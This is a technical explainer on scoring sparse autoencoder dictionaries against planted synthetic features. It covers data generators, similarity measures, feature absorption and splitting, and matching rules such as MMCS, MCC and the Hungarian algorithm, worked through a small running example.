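# Matching an oversized learned dictionary to a smaller set of known true features

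## Planted features, learned dictionaries and the problem of unequal numbers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks the internal activity of a larger network into simpler parts. A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network gives each concept its own direction in the space of vectors and lets these directions overlap, so it can represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. An SAE learns a list of candidate directions, called its dictionary, and rewrites each vector as a sum of a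 few of them. Researchers hope that the dictionary entries match the features the network uses.

Nobody can check that hope directly, because the true list of a language model's features is unknown. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number they could use to judge whether their SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them and relied on several partial signs instead. They say toy models with a known answer were crucial to their early progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that researchers can compute how close an SAE comes to the truth only on synthetic data. Researchers therefore plant the features themselves: they choose a set of directions, build artificial vectors out of them, train an SAE on the vectors alone, and compare the learned dictionary with the original directions.

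That comparison is easy to picture when the dictionary has as many entries as planted features. When it has more, some entries must be duplicates or surplus, and the experimenter has to decide what counts as success.

### Making the data

The experimenter picks N unit vectors g₁, g₂ and so on, in a space of d dimensions. For each data vector the experimenter then draws N coefficients, almost all of them zero, and adds up the directions in those amounts:

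x = Σᵢ aᵢgᵢ

A planted feature is one of these directions together with a record of when it is active, meaning when its coefficient is above zero. The experimenter knows both the direction and the record.

Generators range from very simple to fairly elaborate. The smallest test in *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) used 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. In one version of its data, every feature had a 0.625% chance of being active. In the other, the chances ranged from about 0.0003% to about 6%, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers see in practice.

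*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has the most realistic of these generators, which plants 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The generator first draws correlated random numbers, one per feature, and switches on each feature whose number passes a threshold chosen to give that feature its intended frequency. It then draws a size for every active feature. Finally, it applies a hierarchy to the 10,880 features that sit in trees. A child feature can be active only while its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", so the generator multiplies the child's size by zero whenever the parent is off.

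Failure on such data is stronger evidence than success. The vectors are constructed as sums of sparse directions, as SAEs assume, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a lower bound, since a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that success establishes recovery for the chosen generator, and that extending the conclusion to a trained network would require knowing how that network's own features behave.

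### What the autoencoder learns

An SAE with L latents has two halves. The encoder computes one activation per latent:

zⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · (x − b) + tⱼ)

The vector wⱼ and the number tⱼ belong to latent j, b is a shared offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input from the activations, using one unit vector uⱼ per latent, its decoder direction:

x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼuⱼ + b

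Training adjusts all these quantities to reduce a loss with two terms, the reconstruction error and a penalty on activity:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

A larger λ makes activity sparser but reconstruction worse. Some designs drop the penalty and limit activity directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

A latent is one decoder direction plus one activation, the same two parts that make up a planted feature. Shi and colleagues avoid calling it a "feature" because the test has to establish whether a latent corresponds to a feature.

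The loss does not include the planted directions, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data well without recovering them, and recovery has to be measured by comparing the dictionary with the planted set. Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* was an early demonstration that SAEs can find the planted directions anyway. The result slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought it quite possible that the network would reconstruct well and recover badly. Korznikov and colleagues later found such a case. On their equal-frequency data, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the vectors, but for one of the three, BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 planted features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features from the same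 data. All four designs had the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity, so neither can explain the failures.

### Two ways of having too many entries

A dictionary can be large relative to the number of dimensions in the space or to the number of true features, and the literature does not reliably distinguish these two meanings.

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more latents than the space has dimensions (L > d). If a network uses superposition to pack more than d features into d dimensions, a dictionary needs more than d latents to give each feature its own. A dictionary is oversized when it has more latents than there are planted features (L > N). In a real language model, L and d are known but N is not, so researchers can check whether a dictionary is overcomplete but not whether it is oversized. Researchers choose the dictionary's width, L, and Shi and colleagues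 warn against reading it as a count of features. They cite a dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in which only about 12 million were live.

Experiments on planted features cover most combinations of dictionary size, feature count and dimension. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy model with four latents and four features in a 50-dimensional space. In *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning* (2020), Sulam, You and Zhu planted 70 directions in 50 dimensions and increased the learned dictionary from 70 entries to 500. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a sweep of widths from 50 to 10,000 in a 1,000-dimensional space, in one case with 500 planted features. In that case, a dictionary with between 500 and 1,000 entries is oversized, because it has more entries than there are planted features, but not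 overcomplete, because it has fewer entries than dimensions.

| Experiment | Dimensions (d) | Planted features (N) | Latents (L) | Overcomplete? | Oversized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 50 | 4 | 4 | no | no |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 100 | 3,200 | 3,200 | yes | no |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 768 | 16,384 | 4,096 | yes | no, undersized |
| Sulam and colleagues | 50 | 70 | 70 to 500 | yes | above 70 |
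| *Beyond a Bag of Features* | 1,000 | 500 | 50 to 10,000 | above 1,000 | above 500 |

Terms for dictionary size vary between papers. Sulam and colleagues call a dictionary "redundant" if it has more entries than dimensions and "over-realized" if it has more entries than the true dictionary. Song and colleagues use "redundant" for the second case. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), which studies how researchers score learned representations in general, uses "overcomplete" for a representation with more learned codes than true factors, which is the oversized case. Readers who see any of these terms in a results table need to check d, N and L before comparing numbers.

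### What recovery means when the numbers differ

Suppose first that L = N. Reordering the latents doesn't change the reconstruction, so a method cannot recover their original order and doesn't need to. In classical dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative, flipping the sign of a direction makes no difference either. Perfect recovery then means the learned dictionary is a permutation of the planted one, apart from such flips. Sulam and colleagues quote the usual error measure for this case, which is the smallest total squared distance between the two sets of directions over all reorderings and sign flips.

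*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) supports the definition with a proof. Any dictionary that has the same number of entries and the same sparsity limit as the true one, and that reproduces every vector exactly, must be the true dictionary in another order. The proof assumes that different sparse combinations of directions stay distinguishable, and that the data is rich enough to cover every combination of features up to the sparsity limit. A child feature that never appears without its parent generally breaks the second assumption, so equal numbers make perfect recovery easy to define but do not guarantee it. The four-feature model of Chanin and colleagues contains such a pair, and there the SAE reconstructed the data perfectly with one latent pointing along the sum of parent and child.

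When the learned dictionary has more entries than there are planted features (L > N), no permutation can match one set to the other. Sulam and colleagues ask how to evaluate recovery when the estimate and the truth belong to different spaces. They take each planted direction, find the closest learned one, and average the squared distances. The result is zero exactly when every planted direction has a perfect match, whatever else the dictionary contains. Conjecture's score also leaves out every learned entry that is not the closest to some planted feature. Joshi and colleagues take a similar approach in identifiability theory, which studies when data determines its hidden causes. The standard definitions there assume equal numbers of learned codes and true factors. Their extension requires only that some subset of the learned codes recover the factors in question, and it disregards the rest.

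These definitions are reasonable but lenient. A dictionary that contains all 70 planted directions plus 430 random ones still has a distance of zero. Many different dictionaries can therefore get a perfect score, and separate training runs may produce different ones. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 planted features. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the learned dictionaries matched the planted one at 0.95 but matched each other at only 0.77. They attribute the gap to several latents matching the same feature about equally well, so that different runs end up with different selections.

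An experimenter who scores an oversized dictionary therefore has two questions to ask:

- Was each planted feature found? This is a question about the N planted features, and it resembles recall in a search engine: how much of what exists did the search return?
- Does each latent stand for something planted? This is a question about the L latents, and it resembles precision: how much of what the search returned is real?

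When L = N and every planted feature has its own exact latent, the answer to both questions is yes, because no latents are left over. In an oversized dictionary, the two answers can differ arbitrarily. The second question is arguably closer to what a user of SAEs needs, because someone studying a real model sees only the latents and has no planted list to show which are surplus.

"Found" also has two meanings, and a latent can satisfy one without the other. Peng and colleagues define direction recovery as some decoder direction lying close to the planted one, and activation recovery as some latent's activity closely tracking the feature's activity.

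### A running example

A small case brings all of this together. It has three planted features, p, c and q, at right angles to one another.

- p is active 20% of the time, with size 3.
- c is active on half of p's occasions and at no other time, with size 4. It is a child of p.
- q is active 20% of the time, independently of the other two, with a fixed size s.

The learned dictionary has five latents, so it is oversized by two.

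- u1 = p. It fires when p is active without c.
- u2 = 0.6p + 0.8c. It fires when c is active.
- u3 = q and u4 = q. Each fires on half of q's occasions, and they never fire together.
- u5 = 0.5c + 0.87r, where r is a direction unrelated to any planted feature. It never fires.

All five are unit vectors (for u2, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1; the 0.87 in u5 is rounded). The example works in any space of at least four dimensions, though the dictionary is overcomplete in four dimensions and not in fifty.

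Only six situations can occur, and the reconstruction is exact in each.

| Active features | Share of data | Data vector | Latents that fire | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64% | 0 | none | 0 |
| p | 8% | 3p | u1 at 3 | 3p |
| p, c | 8% | 3p + 4c | u2 at 5 | 5(0.6p + 0.8c) = 3p + 4c |
| q | 16% | sq | u3 or u4 at s | sq |
| p, q | 2% | 3p + sq | u1 at 3; u3 or u4 at s | 3p + sq |
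| p, c, q | 2% | 3p + 4c + sq | u2 at 5; u3 or u4 at s | 3p + 4c + sq |

Latents u1 and u2 have the structure that Chanin and colleagues observed in their trained toy model, and an ordinary encoder can produce it. With the offsets at zero, suppose u1's encoder vector is p − 0.75c. Its activation is 3 when p is active alone and 3 − 3 = 0 when c is also active. An encoder vector of 1.25c gives u2 an activation of 5 whenever c is active and 0 otherwise. This is feature absorption, in which a general feature's latent fails to activate because a more specific latent represents both features. Latents u3 and u4 are a simple case of feature splitting, in which several latents divide up the occasions when one feature is active. The example assumes this split, but a trained encoder would need some further difference between q's occasions to produce it.

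Nothing in the training loss indicates a problem. Reconstruction error is zero, as it would be with the planted dictionary, and the learned description is sparser. On average, 0.4 latents are active per data vector (0.1 for u1, 0.1 for u2, 0.2 for u3 and u4 together), compared with 0.5 planted features (0.2 for p, 0.1 for c, 0.2 for q).

Which planted features this dictionary has recovered depends on whether the experimenter compares directions or activity. The directions of p and q each have an exact match in the dictionary, while c's has none. However, c is the only planted feature with a latent that fires whenever the feature is active and at no other time.

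## Measuring how alike one latent and one planted feature are

To score a dictionary, the experimenter first measures how similar each latent is to each planted feature. The results fill a table with L rows and N columns, which every later scoring step uses. Researchers compute each entry by comparing directions, comparing activity, or removing the latent and observing what changes.

### Comparing directions

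The usual measure is the cosine between the latent's decoder direction and the planted direction. Both are unit vectors, so the cosine is simply their dot product:

cosine(i, j) = gᵢ · uⱼ

For the running example, this gives:

| Latent | p | c | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| u2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| u3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| u4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| u5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

By cosine, u1, u3 and u4 are perfect, u2 is a mixture that leans towards c, and u5 is a poor match for c.

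Cosine takes little compute because it uses only the weights, so it contains no information about when a latent fires. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), a paper on tracing latents from one layer of a language model to the next, points out that a high cosine does not establish that two latents are active on the same tokens or that one affects the other. In the running example, u5 never fires but has a cosine of 0.5 with c.

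What a cosine means also depends on how far apart the planted directions are. In one condition of *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026), all 16 planted directions share a component, weighted so that the cosine between two of them is typically around 0.7. A latent that matched one of these directions exactly would therefore also score about 0.7 with each of the other fifteen.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the sign of the similarity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the absolute value, so a latent pointing exactly away from a planted feature gets the maximum score, while Peng and colleagues keep the sign. Dropping the sign is harmless in classical dictionary learning, but an ordinary SAE cannot produce negative activations, so a latent pointing along −p cannot represent a planted feature p. Negative components are also a practical concern, because SAEs with the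 wrong level of sparsity mix positive and negative components of correlated features into their latents (*Sparse but Wrong*, 2025).

An experimenter can also compare the planted direction with the latent's encoder vector wⱼ, scaled to unit length. In the running example, u1's encoder vector is p − 0.75c, which has a cosine of 0.8 with p and −0.6 with c. u2's encoder vector is 1.25c, which has a cosine of 1.0 with c. By encoder cosine, u2 is a perfect match and u1 is flawed, the reverse of the decoder result. The two measures disagree because the encoder determines when a latent fires, while the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

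Encoder cosine is harder to interpret when planted directions overlap. Suppose features A and B have a cosine of 0.5. An encoder vector that measures the size of A without interference from B must be at right angles to B, so its cosine with A is at most 0.87 even when the measurement is perfect. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares SAEs with each other, notes that encoder and decoder cosines can select the same partner for a latent even when both similarities are only moderate. Agreement on the partner is therefore weaker evidence of a match than high similarity.

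### Comparing activity

Measures of activity set the planted feature's coefficients aᵢ against the latent's activations zⱼ. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare two such records by their uncentred co-activation:

co-activation(i, j) = E[aᵢzⱼ] / √(E[aᵢ²] E[zⱼ²])

Here E is the average over the data. The formula is again a cosine, now between two lists of activations, and it lies between 0 and 1 because no activation is negative. In the running example, p has size 3 on 20% of vectors and u1 fires at 3 on half of those, so their co-activation is 0.9 / √(1.8 × 0.9), or 0.71. Co-activation is also 0.71 for u3 and q and for u4 and q, and it is 1.0 for u2 and c.

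Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. The subtraction matters for features that are often active. If u3 and p are active independently, their Pearson correlation is 0, but their co-activation is 0.14, because they are sometimes active together by chance. The most common feature in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is active on about 40% of vectors. An unrelated latent that was active equally often would have a co-activation of about 0.4 with it.

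Either formula has to include the vectors on which only the latent or only the planted feature is active. Without them, u1 and p would look identical, since both have size 3 whenever both are active. *SharedSAE* (2026), which correlates activations across language models, keeps such vectors because a latent that fires in one model and not in another is a real disagreement between the models.

These measures do not have standard names. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses "MCC" for an average Pearson correlation between activations, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it for an average of absolute decoder cosines.

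A simpler approach disregards size and treats the latent as a yes-or-no detector of the planted feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's occasions on which the latent fires. Firing F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Latent u1 fires only when p is active, so its precision for p is 1.0. It misses the half of p's occasions when c is also active, so its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. The full table, assuming that the division of q between u3 and u4 has nothing to do with p or c, is:

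| Latent | p | c | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.13 |
| u2 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| u3 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| u4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| u5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The small entries come from features that happen to be active together. The large entries nearly reverse the results in the cosine table. Only u2 now gets a perfect score, and the three latents whose directions match perfectly get 0.67.

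Activity also doesn't show whether u1 or u2 is the better match for p, because each fires on half of p's occasions and at no other time. Suvorikova and colleagues derive the co-activations under absorption when the two features have proportional sizes. If a share φ of the general feature's energy (its mean squared activation) has moved to the specific latent, the general latent has a co-activation of √(1 − φ) with the general feature, and the specific latent has √φ. In the running example φ is one half, so both are 0.71. If c were active on more than half of p's occasions, u2 would be the closest latent to p by activity, even though its direction leans towards c.

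### Why a high score on one measure says little about the other

Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even when the SAE reconstructs every vector exactly.

- Take a single direction g that appears in the data with varying size. One latent handles sizes up to 2 and another handles anything larger, and both have g as their decoder direction. The two latents have a cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0, because they never fire together.
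- Take two directions at right angles that are always active together with equal size, and give each its own latent. The two latents have a cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

The proof compares latents with each other, but a planted feature has the same two parts as a latent, so the same problem arises when comparing a latent with a planted feature. In the first construction, each latent's co-activation with the planted feature is the square root of the share of the feature's energy it handles. A latent that handles 1% of the energy has a co-activation of 0.1 with the feature, even though their cosine is 1. In the second construction, the latent for one planted direction has perfect co-activation with the other planted feature.

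Peng and colleagues give an identity that produces a less extreme disagreement whenever one feature implies another. If c is active only when p is, then for any λ of zero or more:

aₚp + a꜀c = (aₚ + λa꜀)p + a꜀(c − λp)

The right-hand side describes a different dictionary that gives the same reconstruction, and its latents fire on exactly the same occasions as p and c. With λ = 0.75, the running example could have these two latents instead of u1 and u2:

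- v1 = p, which fires at 3 when p is active alone and at 6 when c is active too.
- v2 = 0.8c − 0.6p, which fires at 5 when c is active.

The reconstruction is still exact, since 6p + 5(0.8c − 0.6p) = 3p + 4c. Firing F1 is 1.0 for v1 with p and for v2 with c, so there is no absorption. But v2 has a cosine of only 0.8 with c, the same as u2. With absolute values, u2 and v2 have identical rows in the cosine table (0.6, 0.8 and 0). Yet in u2's dictionary p's latent misses half of p's occurrences, while in v2's dictionary every latent fires correctly. Keeping the sign distinguishes u2 from v2, because v2's cosine with p is −0.6.

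The disagreement also shows up in trained SAEs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the variation in the sizes of their planted features, the average matched cosine rose and the average F1 fell for every SAE design they tested. They explain that occasional large activations make a direction easier to find, while small ones are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths trained on text embeddings from a Gemini model. They counted a latent in the 4,096-latent SAE as persistent if it had a counterpart in every larger SAE. With a threshold of 0.7 for both measures, 72.6% of latents were persistent by decoder cosine and 59.7% by the Pearson correlation of activations. For a second embedding model, the figures were closer, at 69.4% and 66.4%.

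Comparisons between methods may be less sensitive to the choice of similarity measure than scores for individual features. *Beyond SAEs* paired latents from separate training runs on an image model, once by decoder cosine and once by their activity on 50,000 images. Its three consistency measures ranked the SAE designs in the same order under both pairings.

### Comparing effects

A third way to compare a latent with a planted feature is to remove each from the data vector and see whether the consequences are alike. Let F be the function that turns a vector into some output, such as the rest of a neural network. Removing latent j, or planted feature i, changes the output by:

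eⱼ(x) = F(x − zⱼuⱼ) − F(x)

eᵢ(x) = F(x − aᵢgᵢ) − F(x)

Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity between latents as the average agreement of these changes, scaled like a cosine. Applied to a latent and a planted feature, it is:

causal similarity(i, j) = E[eᵢ · eⱼ] / √(E‖eᵢ‖² E‖eⱼ‖²)

The simplest choice of F returns the vector unchanged. Causal similarity is then the product of co-activation and decoder cosine. In the running example, u1 gets 0.71 for p, u3 and u4 get 0.71 for q, and u2 gets 0.8 for c. No latent gets a perfect score, because that now requires both the right direction and the right activity.

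For other functions, Suvorikova and colleagues work with a first-order approximation based on the Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. If J is the same for every input, then:

causal similarity(i, j) ≈ co-activation(i, j) × cos(Jgᵢ, Juⱼ)

A cosine cannot exceed 1 in absolute value, so the approximate causal similarity cannot exceed co-activation. A latent that is rarely active together with a planted feature therefore cannot have a similar effect overall, even if their directions match exactly. If J varies with the input, a similar bound holds for co-activation weighted toward inputs where the output is sensitive.

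Decoder cosine provides no such bound. J can send two orthogonal directions to the same output, in which case causal similarity equals co-activation even though the cosine is 0. J can also cancel what two nearly parallel directions share and leave only their difference. Suvorikova and colleagues construct such pairs with exactly opposite effects, and their formula allows this at a cosine of 0.98.

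The approximation can be inaccurate when F is strongly curved. For example, F(z) = z + Kz³ has slope 1 at zero, so the first-order estimate of the change in output from removing a contribution of size 1 there is −1, while the actual change is −1 − K. Planted data often has no downstream network, so the experimenter has to choose an F to define the measure.

### An intervention test of cosine matches

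*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested directly whether latents with a high cosine do what the match suggests. Bal first trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature was independently active 5% of the time. The training loss weighted some features more heavily than others, and the network dropped the 10 least important, leaving 22 with usable directions. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors, so the dictionaries were heavily oversized.

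The test compared two TopK SAEs. One kept 4 latents active per vector, and in earlier runs this setting had recovered all 22 features at a cosine of at least 0.90. The other kept 13 active, a setting that had recovered only 11% on average, and Bal included it as a deliberately poor example. For each feature, Bal picked the latent with the highest absolute cosine and carried out two interventions:

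- **Removal.** Bal presented the feature on its own, set the latent's activation to zero and measured how far the feature's output fell, relative to the average change in the other outputs.
- **Steering.** Bal presented inputs without the feature, forced the latent on and measured how far the feature's output rose.

In the better SAE, removing the matched latent typically affected the intended feature about 169 times as much as the others. In the worse SAE, the typical effect was zero because 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. The better SAE also had two matched latents like this, both with an absolute cosine above 0.9999.

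The 17 cases are 77% of all best matches, good or bad, not 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar, as Bal's abstract says. Bal reports only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92. A later re-run with stricter control over randomness gives a usable rate. In the better SAE, all 22 features passed the bar and 2 of their latents were silent. In the poorer one, 18 passed and 3 of their latents were silent. Bal attributes the changed counts to the re-run settling on different weights. Even so, the exact numbers are weak evidence when the share of features recovered can go from about 11% to 18 of 22.

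All five silent matches in the re-run occurred because the compression network had stored certain pairs of features in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one latent for each pair. For example, one latent fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, which points in nearly the opposite direction. Under absolute cosine, that latent counts as recovering both features. Its signed cosine with feature 8 would have been about −1, so these five cases are evidence against dropping the sign, and much weaker evidence against cosine in general. The clearest case that sign does not explain is a match at 0.924 in the poorer SAE, whose latent narrowly missed being among the 13 active ones. It both passed the match threshold and failed to fire only when Bal ran the code on Windows.

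However, steering the same five latents in the negative direction raised the intended feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs. A latent that is useless for detecting a feature can therefore still be effective for changing it, although the SAE's encoder would never produce the negative activation this requires.

Presenting features one at a time is a serious limitation. *Beyond a Bag of Features* found that some latents that fire for isolated features stop firing when features are combined, most clearly with ten planted features. In the running example, u1 fires whenever p appears alone, so it would pass Bal's test even though it misses half of p's occurrences in the generated data. Presenting c alone would also be misleading, because the generator never produces c without p. Latent u2 would fire at 5 and add 3p to the reconstruction, although p is absent.

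Evidence from real language models is limited and mixed. Bal applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2 using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those had a silent latent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined 2,872 latents from LlamaScope, a published set of SAEs. Each latent's decoder direction was close to the model's own vector for a single token. Every latent fired on its token at least once in 4,096 text sequences, and removing the latent lowered the model's score for that token in 88.3% of cases. Firing once is a weak test, but the result suggests that completely silent matches are not typical of every dictionary.

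### Dead latents and the cut-off for firing

Two further choices can change the results without any change to the SAE.

A dead latent, one that never fires on the evaluation data, still has a decoder direction and therefore a row in the cosine table. Its F1 with every planted feature is 0, and its activity correlations are undefined because computing them would mean dividing by zero. The experimenter can include dead latents in the average or leave them out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with the planted feature closest in direction and average F1 over all latents. In the running example, that average is 0.60 with the dead latent u5 and 0.75 without it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies whether latents reappear across training runs, reports rates over all latents unless it marks them as "live-only". *SharedSAE* matches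 latents from separately trained SAEs only if they fire at least 10 times.

Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the amount of evaluation data. A perfect latent for one of Korznikov and colleagues' rarest features, active on about three vectors in a million, would probably look dead in a test on 100,000 vectors.

The other choice is how large an activation must be to count as firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count anything above zero, which is simple but includes small activations caused by other features. In their benchmark, a planted direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. When that cosine is positive, a neighbour active at size 5 contributes 0.75 along the feature's own direction. Unless the encoder cancels this contribution or its offset suppresses it, the latent fires even when its feature is absent, which lowers its precision.

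Peng and colleagues instead use whichever cut-off gives the best F1. In their experiments with labelled text, they choose both the latent and the cut-off on one part of the data and compute the score on another, which guards against fitting noise. Choosing the cut-off by F1 penalises small leaks less, but it can also credit one latent with two features. Latent v1 from the alternative dictionary above fires at 3 when p is active alone and at 6 when c is active too. It therefore detects p perfectly with a cut-off of 0 and c perfectly with a cut-off of 4, even though its direction is exactly p.

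Some SAE designs have no fixed cut-off during training. BatchTopK, for example, keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of vectors, so whether a latent fires on one vector depends on the others in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) therefore gives each latent its own fixed cut-off, chosen on 5 million tokens so that the latent fires about as often as it did under the batch rule.

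## Rules for deciding which latent answers to which feature

A matching rule uses the similarity table to match latents to planted features. The score is usually the average similarity of the matched pairs. Rules differ in whether every planted feature or every latent must have a partner, and in whether two features or two latents can share a partner. In the formulas below, s(i, j) is the similarity between planted feature i and latent j, and the examples use decoder cosine.

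### The best latent for each planted feature

The simplest rule goes through the planted features and picks the most similar latent for each. The average of these similarities is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used in Conjecture's 2022 experiments:

MMCS = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j)

In the running example, the best latents for p, c and q have cosines of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, so MMCS is 2.8/3, or 0.93. Calculating it takes a single pass through the table, which requires far less computation than filling the table, where each cosine takes d multiplications.

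Under this rule, two planted features can share a latent, and surplus latents don't affect the score. In the running example, u5 and one of the two copies of q could point in any direction without lowering the score.

Adding a latent to a finished dictionary can never lower MMCS, because the maximum over a larger set is at least as high. Training a wider dictionary from scratch can lower it, because all the latents change, and Conjecture's widest dictionaries scored slightly lower.

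MMCS also depends on which dictionary's entries you average over. When the Conjecture team compared two learned dictionaries of different sizes, they averaged over the smaller one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe the same score as an average over the first of the two SAEs. Averaging over latents therefore gives a different quantity from averaging over planted features, though both are called MMCS.

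### One-to-one matching

One-to-one matching does not allow sharing. Among all the ways of pairing planted features with latents so that nothing appears twice, it selects the one with the highest total similarity. Song and colleagues take the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals, and define it for dictionaries as:

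MCC = (1/min(L, N)) × max over matchings M of Σ |s(i, j)|

The sum runs over the pairs (i, j) in M, which contains one pair for each entry in the smaller dictionary. MCC is called GT-MCC when one dictionary is the planted one and PW-MCC when both come from training runs. In the running example, the best M pairs p with u1, c with u2, and q with either u3 or u4. This gives an MCC of 0.93, the same as MMCS.

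The two scores separate when two planted features need the same latent. Suppose the experimenter deletes u1 from the dictionary. The cosines that remain are:

| Latent | p | c | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| u2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| u3 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| u4 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| u5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Latent u2 is now the closest to both p and c. MMCS counts it for both features and falls to (0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0)/3, or 0.80. A one-to-one matching can assign u2 to only one of them. Assigning u2 to c leaves p with a latent at right angles to p, for a total of 0.8 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.8. Assigning u2 to p leaves c with u5, for a total of 0.6 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 2.1. The second total is higher, so u2 goes to p although it is closer to c, and MCC is 0.70.

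This is harmless if the experimenter only wants an average, but it can mislead anyone who reads the individual pairs. The latent u2 fires exactly when c is active, so its firing F1 for c is 1.0. The optimal matching instead pairs c with u5, which never fires, so the F1 of that pair is 0. A per-feature report based on the matching would list c as undetected, even though u2 detects it perfectly.

#### Finding the best matching

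Trying every matching is feasible only for tiny dictionaries. Five latents and three planted features can be matched in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways. For the 160 latents and 80 planted features in Song and colleagues' oversized experiment, the number of matchings has more than 160 digits.

Greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the most similar pair still available, can miss the best answer. Without u1, it would match q to u3 at a similarity of 1.0 and then c to u2 at 0.8, leaving nothing for p. The result would be 0.60 instead of 0.70.

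The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, avoids this by revising earlier choices through chains of reassignments. Starting from the greedy result, one such chain moves u2 from c to p and gives u5 to c, which changes the total by −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = +0.3. When no chain can raise the total further, the matching is optimal.

The standard routine in SciPy, a software library for scientific computing, accepts tables with unequal numbers of rows and columns and leaves the surplus rows or columns unassigned. It minimizes the total of the matched entries, so a user can supply the similarities with their signs reversed. Leaving latents unassigned is equivalent to adding L − N dummy features that have zero similarity to every latent and matching the surplus latents to them. The dummies add nothing to the total and are not counted in the denominator.

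In the worst case, the algorithm's running time grows as the square of the smaller count multiplied by the larger count. For Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, with 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, that is about 275 billion basic steps. Finding the maxima takes 67 million comparisons.

#### What MCC leaves out

When there are at least as many latents as planted features, adding a latent cannot lower MCC, just as it cannot lower MMCS, because the old matching is still available. If both scores use the same similarities, MCC cannot exceed MMCS, since no planted feature can be matched to a latent more similar than its closest one. The two scores are equal whenever every planted feature can be matched to its closest latent without sharing. MCC can exceed MMCS if it uses absolute values and MMCS does not.

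When the dictionary is smaller than the planted set, MCC divides by L instead of N, and planted features without a partner drop out of the average. A dictionary consisting only of u3, one of three planted features, has an MCC of 1.0 but an MMCS of 0.33. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, a perfect MCC would still leave 12,288 planted features with no latent. If an experimenter increases L from below N to above it, MCC switches from averaging over latents to averaging over planted features, and part of any change in MCC may come from that switch.

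### The best planted feature for each latent

Reversing the direction gives every latent a partner. The reverse average is the mean similarity between each latent and its closest planted feature:

reverse average = (1/L) Σⱼ maxᵢ s(i, j)

In the running example, the best matches for u1 to u5 are 1.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5, which average 0.86. Computing the score still takes a single pass through the table. Surplus latents now affect the score because each one is included in the average. A latent that resembles no planted direction lowers the score, while an exact duplicate of a planted direction raises it, or leaves it at 1 if it is already there.

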